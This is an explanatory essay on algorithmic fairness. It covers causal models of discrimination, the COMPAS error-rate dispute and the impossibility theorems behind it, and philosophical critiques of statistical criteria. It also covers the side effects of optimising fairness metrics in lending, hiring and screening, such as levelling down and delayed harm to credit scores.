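Judea Pearl, who developed much of this causal framework, supports it with a US court ruling. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) recounts, the ruling asks whether an employer would have acted the same way "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else been the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the objection in steps:

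1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes others to treat them worse.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if a researcher can change it and trace the effects of that change alone.
3. Race is socially constructed. Norms about names, schooling and work are part of what race is, so nobody can change it separately from them.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

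Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the third step with an analogy. Believing in the Pope's infallibility and attending Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would mean something different. A causal diagram would treat its meaning as unchanged. They think sex is similar, and that a researcher who changes an applicant's sex while holding choice of department fixed has removed part of what being a woman means in that society.

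Causal modellers mostly reply that they don't need to change race itself. Kusner and colleagues treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific changes. Others study the effect of perceived race, signals of race or its separate components. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe studying perceived race as the predominant approach in causal research. In a famous experiment, employers offered 50% more interviews to applicants with white-sounding names than to those with Black-sounding names and comparable résumés.

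Mossé and colleagues find these replies inadequate because the components still affect one another's meaning. If a researcher replaces the name "Jamal" on a résumé but leaves a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, the degree may suggest something different to an employer. Mossé and colleagues argue instead that race and its components belong in separate models at different levels of detail. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can turn the object blue and keep it crimson, but its redness still causes the pecking. In the same way, a researcher changes race by changing some of its components, and has to state which ones.

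This reply refutes the claim that causal models cannot represent discrimination at all. Mossé and colleagues accept that deciding which components to change still requires moral judgment. Kohler-Hausmann goes further, arguing that "discrimination" both describes and evaluates an act, so nobody can detect it without a theory of what is fair. Whichever side is right, the résumé experiment is still good evidence that employers responded to names. The objection has more force against path-specific fairness, which requires researchers to separate the effect of being a woman from the effect of choosing a department that women tend to choose.

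### Gains over group comparisons, and the values still missing

Both approaches can find wrongs that group comparisons miss. Under individual fairness, if a lender rejects an applicant for being born in December, she can point to a similar applicant who got a loan, even if the group figures balance. Under counterfactual fairness, an analyst can identify a repayment record as the product of past discrimination, whereas an analyst comparing error rates accepts the record as it is. Counterfactual fairness also rules out a system that strongly favours half of a group and penalises the other half, which an average would hide.

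Someone still has to decide which advantages people should have an equal chance to gain. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan imagine students assigned at random to two racially integrated high schools, only one of which teaches pre-law courses. A law school that admits applicants based on those courses is counterfactually fair, because race makes no difference, but students at the other school never had the chance to take them. In another case, an internship requires fluent Spanish. Every applicant could have studied it at school, but many Hispanic applicants also speak it at home. A Spanish test is counterfactually unfair, although Castro and colleagues think it is consistent with equal opportunity.

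The law school would violate individual fairness only if the similarity measure disregarded the courses. Whether a system meets the criterion also depends on which people the measure compares. Shah points out that if two communities each set a standard for comparisons among their own members, a system can satisfy both standards while giving everyone in one community the lowest possible score and everyone in the other the highest.

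## Why the group criteria conflict

Much of the research on conflicts between fairness metrics began with the 2016 dispute over the COMPAS risk score. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted anyone arrested again within two years as a reoffender, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated a score of 5 or more, which the developer of COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending.

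| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score, or 100% minus the true positive rate. ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been marked risky, and white reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have been marked safe. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, relied on the last row. A medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, so in its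 view the tool treated them alike.

Both calculations can be right because they divide the same number of wrongly flagged defendants by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged were 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, but 37% of the 2,174 it flagged. The 349 white defendants it wrongly flagged were 23% of the 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, but 41% of the 854 it flagged.

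The two sides also had technical disagreements. Northpointe objected to the samples used in some of the other analyses, and ProPublica defended them in its *Technical Response to Northpointe*. ProPublica estimated that just under 4% of its matches between scores and criminal records were wrong, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important mistake in the two-year data, which many later studies have reused. Some critics thought only scores above 7 should count as high risk. The exact percentages are open to correction, but better data would not have made the two sides agree. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates differed at every cut-off, including the one these critics preferred, and proved that some difference was unavoidable.

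### The equation behind the dispute

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. A tool correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If PPV is the predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. The number of wrong flags is therefore also *N* × *p* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by *N*(1 − *p*) gives Chouldechova's equation:

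FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

In the Broward data, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Even with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white ones). These base rates count arrests, so they may partly reflect policing, but the equation holds for whatever outcome is recorded.

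The hypothetical lender faces the same constraint. Suppose it raises its predictive value in group B from 50% to 80%, to match group A, and still approves 80% of the people in group B who would repay. Group B's base rate is 20%, so its false positive rate becomes 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%, compared with 20% in group A. The lender now approves 40 people in group B who would default, instead of 160. It cannot also keep the false positive rate at 20%, because it would then approve 160 people who would default. An 80% predictive value would require it to approve 640 who would repay, and group B has only 200.

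Summaries of this result usually leave out one exception. If the lender approved exactly half of the people who would repay in each group and nobody else, all three rates would be equal, even though it rejected the other half. The lender would have to be certain that everyone it approved would repay, and real lenders seldom are.

### The same conflict in scores

Courts and lenders often use the score itself rather than a yes or no derived from it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for scores. The first is a strict form of calibration within groups. For example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 must have the outcome. The second requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not have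 it. The last two are versions of equalised odds for scores.

They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The core of the argument is short. Let *y* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *x* the average score of people who do not. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals its base rate:

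The equation *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*).

The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups. If the score is imperfect, we can divide to get *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*). The left side is the same for both groups, so the right side must be too, which means the base rates are equal. The only other solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where everyone's score is exactly right. This result holds however the score is produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates.

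Suppose the lender uses the calibrated scores described earlier, 0.8 and 0.2 in group A and 0.5 and about 0.06 in group B. People who would repay have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B. The lender's decisions still satisfy equalised odds, because the theorem restricts scores and not the decisions based on them.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates also conflict when base rates differ. If two groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the lender, this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18-point gap it reported. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which would mean that people who would repay have no better chance of a loan than people who would not. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses this conflict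 in detail. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the theory from particular combinations to every finite checklist of criteria. It also cites a 2024 proof that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

### Allowing small gaps

Few auditors would insist on exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even meeting their conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. How much room this leaves to meet the conditions together depends on the tolerance. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that there is often plenty of room.

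They first consider false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to *γ*, and the base rates differ by *ε*, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet these limits is 4*γ*/*ε* − 4*γ*²/*ε*². With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 20-point gap in base rates, this is 75%. But that share includes every arithmetically possible pair, even the error rates of a coin toss, and a lender may be unable to achieve most of them with the data it has.

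Bell and colleagues found no such formula for predictive value, so they had a computer count the combinations of whole-number percentages that satisfy the criteria. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and they note that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common.

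The gap in the Broward data was 12 points. By Chouldechova's equation, a tool could have had these rates there:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 65% | 71% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 35% |

No rate differs by more than 6 points, so the equation does not by itself explain a 21-point difference in false positive rates. But the tool would probably have to flag white defendants at a lower level of risk than Black defendants, which supporters of a single threshold consider unfair. The lender has less room to adjust because its base rates differ by 30 points. Suppose it changes nothing for group A and uses all of a 5-point tolerance for group B, with a true positive rate of 85% and a predictive value of 75%. Group B's false positive rate is then about 7%, still 13 points below group A's.

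Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, covering 16 prediction tasks, for selections of people that met all three constraints without lowering predictive value. They found selections of every size for boys and girls in Ukraine's school maths exam, where the two base rates were almost equal. They found none for rural and urban pupils in the German-language exam, whose base rates were 27% and 9%, or for boys and girls in the Ukrainian-language exam, whose base rates differed by only 6 points. Yet in US data on travel times they found selections of up to 55% of the sample, despite a 21-point gap between racial groups. Base rates near 50% leave more room for such selections than base rates near zero.

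The software made these selections using data on everyone's actual outcome. The results therefore show that suitable selections exist, but not that a lender could find one before anyone had repaid. Comparing more groups also makes the task harder. When Bell and colleagues divide people by both race and sex, the largest gap in base rates is at least as large as when they divide them by race or sex alone.

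*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues from results like these for using several inconsistent metrics together, and holds that the theorems often overstate the practical trade-offs. This seems right where base rates are close. But the theorems don't determine how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so someone has to decide. Among 1,000 people in each group who would not reoffend, a 5-point difference in false positive rates means 50 more people wrongly flagged in one group. A hospital offering extra appointments might reasonably accept a difference of that size, but a court deciding whom to jail might not.

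A developer can also make base rates equal in a dataset by resampling its records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study in which researchers did this with hiring data. The usual metrics then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit study revealed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

### From conflicting equalities to conflicting duties

The theorems prove that certain equalities exclude one another when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. Some scholars have gone further, concluding that there is no such thing as an unbiased program or that "total fairness cannot be achieved". Those conclusions also require the premise that fairness demands each equality. Chouldechova is more careful, and calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Long rejects the premise for equal false positive rates,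 one of the two criteria in the COMPAS dispute. If Long is right, a court that gives up equal false positive rates for calibration has not traded one kind of fairness for another.

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and rejects the premise for ten of eleven criteria. Hedden imagines people who are each randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads each label, reports it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and the predictor ignores the rooms. Suppose that the coins are divided between the rooms as follows and land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

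| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The predictor fails demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, and passes only calibration within groups. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. The base rates are equal here, so these failures are a separate problem from the one in the theorems. They arise because Room B has more people whose outcomes are hard to predict, as in the earlier example of groups C and D.

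Hedden answers the objection that predicting coins is too trivial to be unfair by arguing that we could attach payoffs to the predictions and still nobody would suffer because of their room. The argument also works without coins. If we divide borrowers between two rooms at random, any calibrated predictor of loan defaults may fail the criteria, depending on who is in which room, but nobody will have been wronged because of their room.

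Hedden admits that race is nothing like a room. It has a history of oppression behind it, and it affects both what people do and what their records contain. One group of critics accepts that the criteria are not necessary for every system. In a summary on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, they say that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of the most common ones. This objection is worth taking seriously because a lender may be to blame for having poor information about one group, whereas nobody chose how informative the coins in Room B would be.

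Calibration is also easy to satisfy in this example, because the labels are accurate by construction. Hedden's other defense of calibration is the usual one, that a score should mean the same thing in every group. But calibration can conflict with other principles. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that coins in Room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in Room B 30%. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated. Hedden would rather drop the requirement that predictors ignore group membership than give up calibration, but accepts that a calibrated predictor can be unfair in other ways.

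### Error ratios as a warning

Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the two sides of the COMPAS dispute nearly the opposite weight. Hellman argues that predictive value concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while fairness is mostly about what the judge then does, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Airport security searches many harmless travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, whereas criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. It would be unfair to treat Black defendants the way airport security treats travellers while giving white defendants the protection of the criminal standard.

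Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In the COMPAS data it is about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman explains that this gap is misleading as evidence of that double standard, because the ratio depends on who is in the pool as well as on the standard. If police arrested the first 100 people they met, a court that applied its usual standard of proof would produce a very different ratio from the one it gets with well-chosen suspects. Hedden's predictor applies the same rule in both rooms, but its ratio is 3 in one and 1 in the other.

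Hellman therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate the records in particular. They may be wrong, as when arrests misrepresent crime, or they may be accurate but result from an earlier injustice. If people whose parents abused them are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts this against a prisoner harms the prisoner a second time for having been a victim. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. The unequal ratio is an additional reason to spend money on better data.

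This claim is more modest than it first sounds, and Hedden, who allows that failing a criterion can be evidence of unfairness, could agree with most of it. But the ratio will usually differ when base rates do, so a difference will also appear in harmless cases. Hellman gives the difference weight mainly for groups with a history of mistreatment, and that history seems to be much of the reason for concern. Belief and action are also harder to separate than Hellman suggests, since a judge who overestimates women's risk from their COMPAS scores will treat them too harshly. Hellman does concede that unequal predictive accuracy can be unfair.

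Hellman's reply to another law professor, Aziz Huq, is stronger. Huq would judge a risk tool by its effect on a minority as a whole, including the people it protects from crime. Hellman imagines an exam on which an A is equally good evidence of knowledge for men and women, but 60 of 66 well-prepared women get one and only 16 of 38 well-prepared men do. Unskilled men who never sat the exam might benefit from less competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who prepared for it. Benefits to other Black people may be a good reason to use a risk tool, but they do not answer a complaint from a Black defendant whom it wrongly flagged.

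Under these theorems, some choices of metric are still better than others, because the reasons for each depend on how an institution will use the prediction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives three cases. A screening test that leads only to a second look should miss the disease equally often in every group. Detention decisions should have equal false positive rates, because each false positive is a person in jail who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated. One objection to the second recommendation is that a false positive rate can fall simply because police arrest more harmless people. This is a disagreement about detention, and people can give better and worse reasons for their positions on it.

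### Widening the view beyond one decision

Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that the conflict looks inescapable only because researchers study one decision at a time, and that it is troubling because of what comes before and after that decision. An unequal society has already given the groups different base rates, and an institution then punishes people who score badly or denies them something they need. Green draws on philosophers and lawyers who met similar dilemmas in debates about equality, and proposes acting on both the inequality and the consequences of a bad score.

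The familiar choice in college admissions is between judging all applicants by one standard, which carries forward the effects of unequal schools, and giving some applicants special treatment. Green proposes improving the schools and making admission matter less by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

Chouldechova's analysis of penalties shows that changing the penalty can reduce the difference in harm between groups. Suppose a court jails everyone with a medium or high COMPAS score for 60 days and releases everyone else. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants then spend an average of 27 days in jail and white defendants 14. If the court cuts the 60 days to 10, the difference falls from 13 days to about two, although both false positive rates stay the same. If a high score led to help instead of jail, a false positive might even benefit the defendant.

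Green also points out that avoiding the conflict the theorem describes is not enough. If Black defendants reoffend more often because of conditions that discrimination has created, a court that followed a perfect predictor would still jail a larger share of them. Hedden starts from a very different position but reaches a similar practical view, comparing risk scores to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers. The better remedy may be to keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes.

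None of this refutes the mathematics, and Green does not claim that it does. A judge ruling on a defendant today cannot wait for schools to improve, and a company that sells risk scores cannot change bail law. Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates, but they would make it possible for an imperfect score to satisfy every criterion, if only by giving everyone the same number.

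## What happens when a fairness metric is optimised

A lender that cannot satisfy every fairness criterion may choose one and ask its developers to build a system that meets it. Developers usually treat this as an optimisation problem. A program searches for the most accurate or profitable decisions that also score well on the chosen metric, so the metric now influences decisions instead of only measuring them.

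### Building a metric into a system

Developers can intervene at three stages. Before training, they can alter the records, for example by giving more weight to members of a disadvantaged group who repaid. During training, they can impose a constraint, such as a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap in selection rates, and let the program find the most profitable model within that limit. They can also use a penalty during training, in which case the program minimises

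(1 − *λ*) × *loss* + *λ* × *unfairness*.

Here the loss is what mistakes cost the lender, the unfairness is the size of the gap, and *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the gap gets. If *λ* is 0, the program minimises only the loss, and if *λ* is 1, it minimises only the gap.

After training, developers can leave a model's scores unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for an imagined lender that profits only from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of repaying. The lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single threshold for all races, 92.8% with thresholds that satisfied equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalised odds and 69.8% with demographic parity.

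Equalised odds often requires a lottery as well. Each threshold gives a group one combination of true positive rate and false positive rate. If the lender predicts repayment better for one group than for the other, there may be no useful pair of thresholds that gives both groups the same combination. The lender then sets two thresholds for the better-predicted group and decides at random for people whose scores fall between them.

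### Whether fairness metrics escape Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) argues that anyone who optimises a fairness metric has to assume an exception to this law.

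They argue that a metric represents fairness only under certain conditions. For example, demographic parity may be the right test if two groups are equally qualified, the records understate one group's qualifications, and everyone selected benefits. But developers give the program only the formula, and any decisions that produce the right numbers will satisfy it, even if they have nothing to do with the reasons for choosing the metric.

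Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by predicting appraisal scores, and biased managers have lowered every woman's score by about the same amount. Lowering the threshold for women by that amount cancels the bias, and the best-qualified women get interviews. Now suppose a disease is equally common in two groups but causes symptoms less often in one of them, so a model finds fewer cases there. To equalise treatment rates, doctors would have to give a treatment with severe side effects to more people in that group without knowing which of them were ill.

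In both cases the groups are alike and the records don't show it, but enforcing parity works only in the employer's case, because the error is the same for every woman and the employer knows its size. That case is therefore an exception to Goodhart's law. Weerts and colleagues conclude that enforcing a metric often fails to produce the fairness that motivated it. Their cases are invented, so they can show how this happens but not how often.

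### Choosing the wrong people within a group

Suppose the hypothetical lender wants equal selection rates and leaves its decisions for group A unchanged. It has to approve 180 more people in group B, and it picks them at random from the 680 it had rejected. Only 40 of those 680 would repay, so about 11 of the new borrowers repay and 169 default. The lender now approves 50% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity.

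Most of these defaults come from the criterion. Even if the lender could identify the 40 people who would repay, 140 of the 180 would still default. The random choice adds the other 29, and it is a fault only if the lender had information that would have helped it choose better.

In *Cherry on the Cake*, Favier and Calders (2024) study systems that choose badly within a group even when they have such information. They say a system cherry-picks if it selects one person and rejects another from the same group who is more likely to succeed. *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, a shorter paper of theirs, gives the example of an employer who hires the five best men and five women at random. The most qualified women lose jobs they deserved. The women who are hired will probably perform worse than the men, which may confirm their colleagues' prejudices.

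Favier and Calders prove that optimisation can lead to cherry-picking even when no one intends it, though researchers usually discuss it as a trick that a malicious institution might use. They describe a college whose admitted women graduate more often than its admitted men, which suggests it holds women to a higher standard. Suppose it admits 100 of each, and 90 women and 70 men graduate. It could lower the women's graduation rate to 70% by admitting another 200 women who each have a 60% chance of graduating, of whom about 120 would graduate, or by admitting 29 women who are certain to drop out. A program that achieves predictive parity with as few extra admissions as possible will select the 29.

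Fairness criteria differ in whether they let an institution select the most promising people in each group. If an institution gains a fixed amount from each success and pays a fixed cost for each person it selects, the most profitable way to meet demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates is to set a threshold for each group and select the people above it. The US Employment Service's race-norming worked in much the same way, ranking applicants within their own ethnic group. Predictive parity and equalised odds can instead force an institution to pass over more promising people in a group for less promising ones.

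Favier and Calders recommend that developers first train a well-calibrated model and then adjust the thresholds. This works less well for equalised odds, which often requires a lottery. Their proofs cover only particular criteria under particular conditions, though they present Goodhart's law for fairness metrics as a mathematical fact. They object only to optimising the metrics, which they consider necessary for describing a system.

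### Levelling down

Suppose a hospital's screening system detects cancer in 180 of the 200 people who have it in one group, and in 140 of the 200 who have it in another. The hospital could satisfy equal opportunity by missing 40 more people in the first group, without helping anyone in the second. Philosophers call this levelling down.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why standard methods tend to equalise detection rates partly by lowering the better-served group's rate. Equal opportunity requires only that the groups share a detection rate, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, and developers usually choose the one that maximises accuracy. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the prediction is uncertain, and both groups contain such cases. Changing some uncertain decisions in each group therefore loses less accuracy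 than finding many more cases in the worse-served group alone, so the program raises that group's rate and lowers the other's until they are equal.

The hypothetical lender would have a similar incentive if it earned one unit on each repaid loan and lost one unit on each default. Under the calibrated scores described earlier, each approved applicant in group A has an 80% chance of repaying, so rejecting one gives up an expected profit of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units. A rejected applicant in group B has about a 6% chance of repaying, so approving one creates an expected loss of about 0.88 units. Closing the 18-point gap in selection rates would cost the lender 159 units if it approved 180 more people in group B, but 108 units if it rejected 180 more people in group A. A program that maximised profit while closing the gap would therefore reject the people in group A, and no one else in group B would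 get a loan.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on benchmark data about income and credit. In each test they report, the software raised the disadvantaged group's rate and lowered the advantaged group's. This does not prove that the advantaged group's losses were avoidable, because the other group's gains might have depended on them. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate of every group.

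Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints as an alternative. These require, for example, that the system detect at least 85% of cancers in every group, so performing worse for the group it already serves well doesn't help a hospital meet the requirement. On the income data, a minimum selection rate helped women as much as ordinary demographic parity did, without changing the men's rate. A higher minimum achieved full parity without lowering the men's rate, but reduced accuracy more.

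Minimum rates suit cancer screening better than lending. A hospital can order more scans, and an unnecessary scan usually does much less harm than a missed cancer. But a minimum selection rate of 50% would require the hypothetical lender to approve 180 more people in group B, most of whom would default.

An employer with five vacancies cannot hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from another. Weerts and colleagues point out that wrongly rejecting someone from an advantaged group in this situation frees a place for someone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can also be justified as a temporary protest. They give the example of Benton County in Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. They think such reasons rarely apply to fairness software, because its developers level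 down by default and seldom notice.

### Gaps between subgroups

A lender can treat two races equally and both sexes equally while treating combinations of race and sex very differently. Suppose groups A and B are racial groups, each with 500 men and 500 women, and the lender makes these decisions:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 50% |
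| Group B | 100 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 50% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex yet approve 80% of the men in group A and only 20% of the women in that group. Requiring equal approval rates only for each race and each sex overall does not prevent this pattern. In 2018 the computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

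One proposal is to limit the disparity for many subgroups, defined by combinations of characteristics, and to give less weight to disparities that affect fewer people. Some such weighting is hard to avoid. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people would contain about ten people per combination on average, and a rate calculated from ten people is mostly noise. But the weighting means that people in very small subgroups get the least protection.

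### Effects on later credit scores

A fairness constraint can also harm people after the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how one round of lending changes a group's credit scores. A person with score *x* repays with probability *ρ*(*x*). Repaying raises the score by *g* points and defaulting lowers it by *h* points, so a loan changes the person's score on average by

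Δ(*x*) = *g* × *ρ*(*x*) − *h* × (1 − *ρ*(*x*)).

The scores of rejected applicants stay the same, so the change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ(*x*) over everyone who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. As the lender approves more people, starting with the highest scores, the average rises at first, then falls once the additional borrowers can expect to lose points.

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan on which the lender expects a profit also raises the borrower's expected score, since a lender usually has more to lose from a default than a borrower does. A lender that only maximises profit therefore never lowers a group's average score. A lender that must also satisfy demographic parity will lower the disadvantaged group's average score if the group is a small enough share of the applicants and if approving its members at the rate the lender would choose for the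 other group would lower that average. The lender then loses less money by lending too much to the small group than by turning away good customers in the large one.

The hypothetical lender illustrates the second condition. With 1,000 applicants in each group, its cheapest way to reach parity is to level down by approving fewer people in group A. If group A had 10,000 applicants, levelling down would mean rejecting 1,800 of them at a cost of 1,080 units. It would then be cheaper to approve 180 more people in group B, which would cost 159 units. The table assumes that a repayment raises a score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 50.

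| | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Group B borrowers who repay | Group B borrowers who default | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50% | 32% | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Demographic parity, groups of equal size | 32% | 32% | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Demographic parity, group A ten times larger | 50% | 50% | 171 | 329 | −8 points |

Equal opportunity would change nothing here, because the lender already satisfies it. In general, Liu and colleagues found that each criterion can lower a group's scores in cases where the other would raise them. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group, which happens if the unconstrained lender approves a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its members who would repay. Using a penalty instead of a strict constraint leads to similar results.

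If the lender underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, it lends them too little, so a fairness constraint that increases lending is more likely to raise their credit scores. Liu and colleagues also suggest maximising the group's average score directly, within a limit on lost profit. This needs an accurate model of how loans affect borrowers, which a lender may not have.

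Liu and colleagues' simulations with credit scores from 2003 agreed with their theory, but they had to assume how scores respond to loans. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that past records cannot show what would have happened under a different policy. It therefore also relies on simulation, and for lending it uses Liu and colleagues' rule for how scores respond.

In the same kind of model, fairness can eventually benefit the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider repeat applications in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Accepting an applicant who is just below the lender's break-even point costs it almost nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and their next loan should be more profitable. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing further.

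They compare policies with different values of *λ*, the weight on fairness. One version of their theorem defines fairness as reducing the burden on the worse-off group, so the program never lowers any group's selection rate. Suppose that accepting a borderline applicant from the disadvantaged group costs the lender less, on average, than rejecting them. Then for any sufficiently small *λ*, including zero, some larger value is at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them. If fairness instead means closing the gap between groups, this result also requires that the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group outweigh any loss from rejecting good applicants in the other group, and that the disadvantaged group not end up better off than the other.

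Valdrighi and colleagues found the predicted effect in simulations based on the credit scores of Black and white Americans, when the lender counted only the results of loans it made. The lender's gain does not prove that borrowers are better off. A lender that judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions can also gain when borrowers default, because badly damaged scores make people easier to classify correctly.

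### Policies that everyone would reject

Members of an admissions committee may all want more diversity and more academic preparation, but disagree about how much each matters relative to the other. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls a policy strongly Pareto dominated if the college could adopt another policy that every member would prefer, whatever weight each puts on the two aims. The paper's 2023 revision proves that, for preferences like these, common fairness criteria almost always lead to such dominated policies. In its admissions example, a college that followed several of these criteria would admit a class that was both less diverse and less well prepared than one it could have chosen by pursuing the two aims directly.

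Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness have the most extreme effect. According to *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, a college in this example with places for a quarter of its applicants would have to admit each applicant with a 25% probability, regardless of preparation or group.

Counterfactual fairness requires that the applicant with the best chance of admission would have had the same chance, on average, as a member of the other group. If she could have had any of a wide range of test scores in that group, the average can be that high only if every applicant with a score in that range also has the best chance. If the range covers everyone, all applicants must have the same chance. The law school in the earlier example avoided this problem because a well-funded school added exactly 10 points to every pupil's score, so the applicant could have had only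 one score in the other group, and the law school could adjust for it.

These results do not rule out every metric. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) revisits the admissions example and argues that unfairness should be measured by how decisions affect people's lives. It reports that a range of policies that are not Pareto dominated can score perfectly on a different metric.

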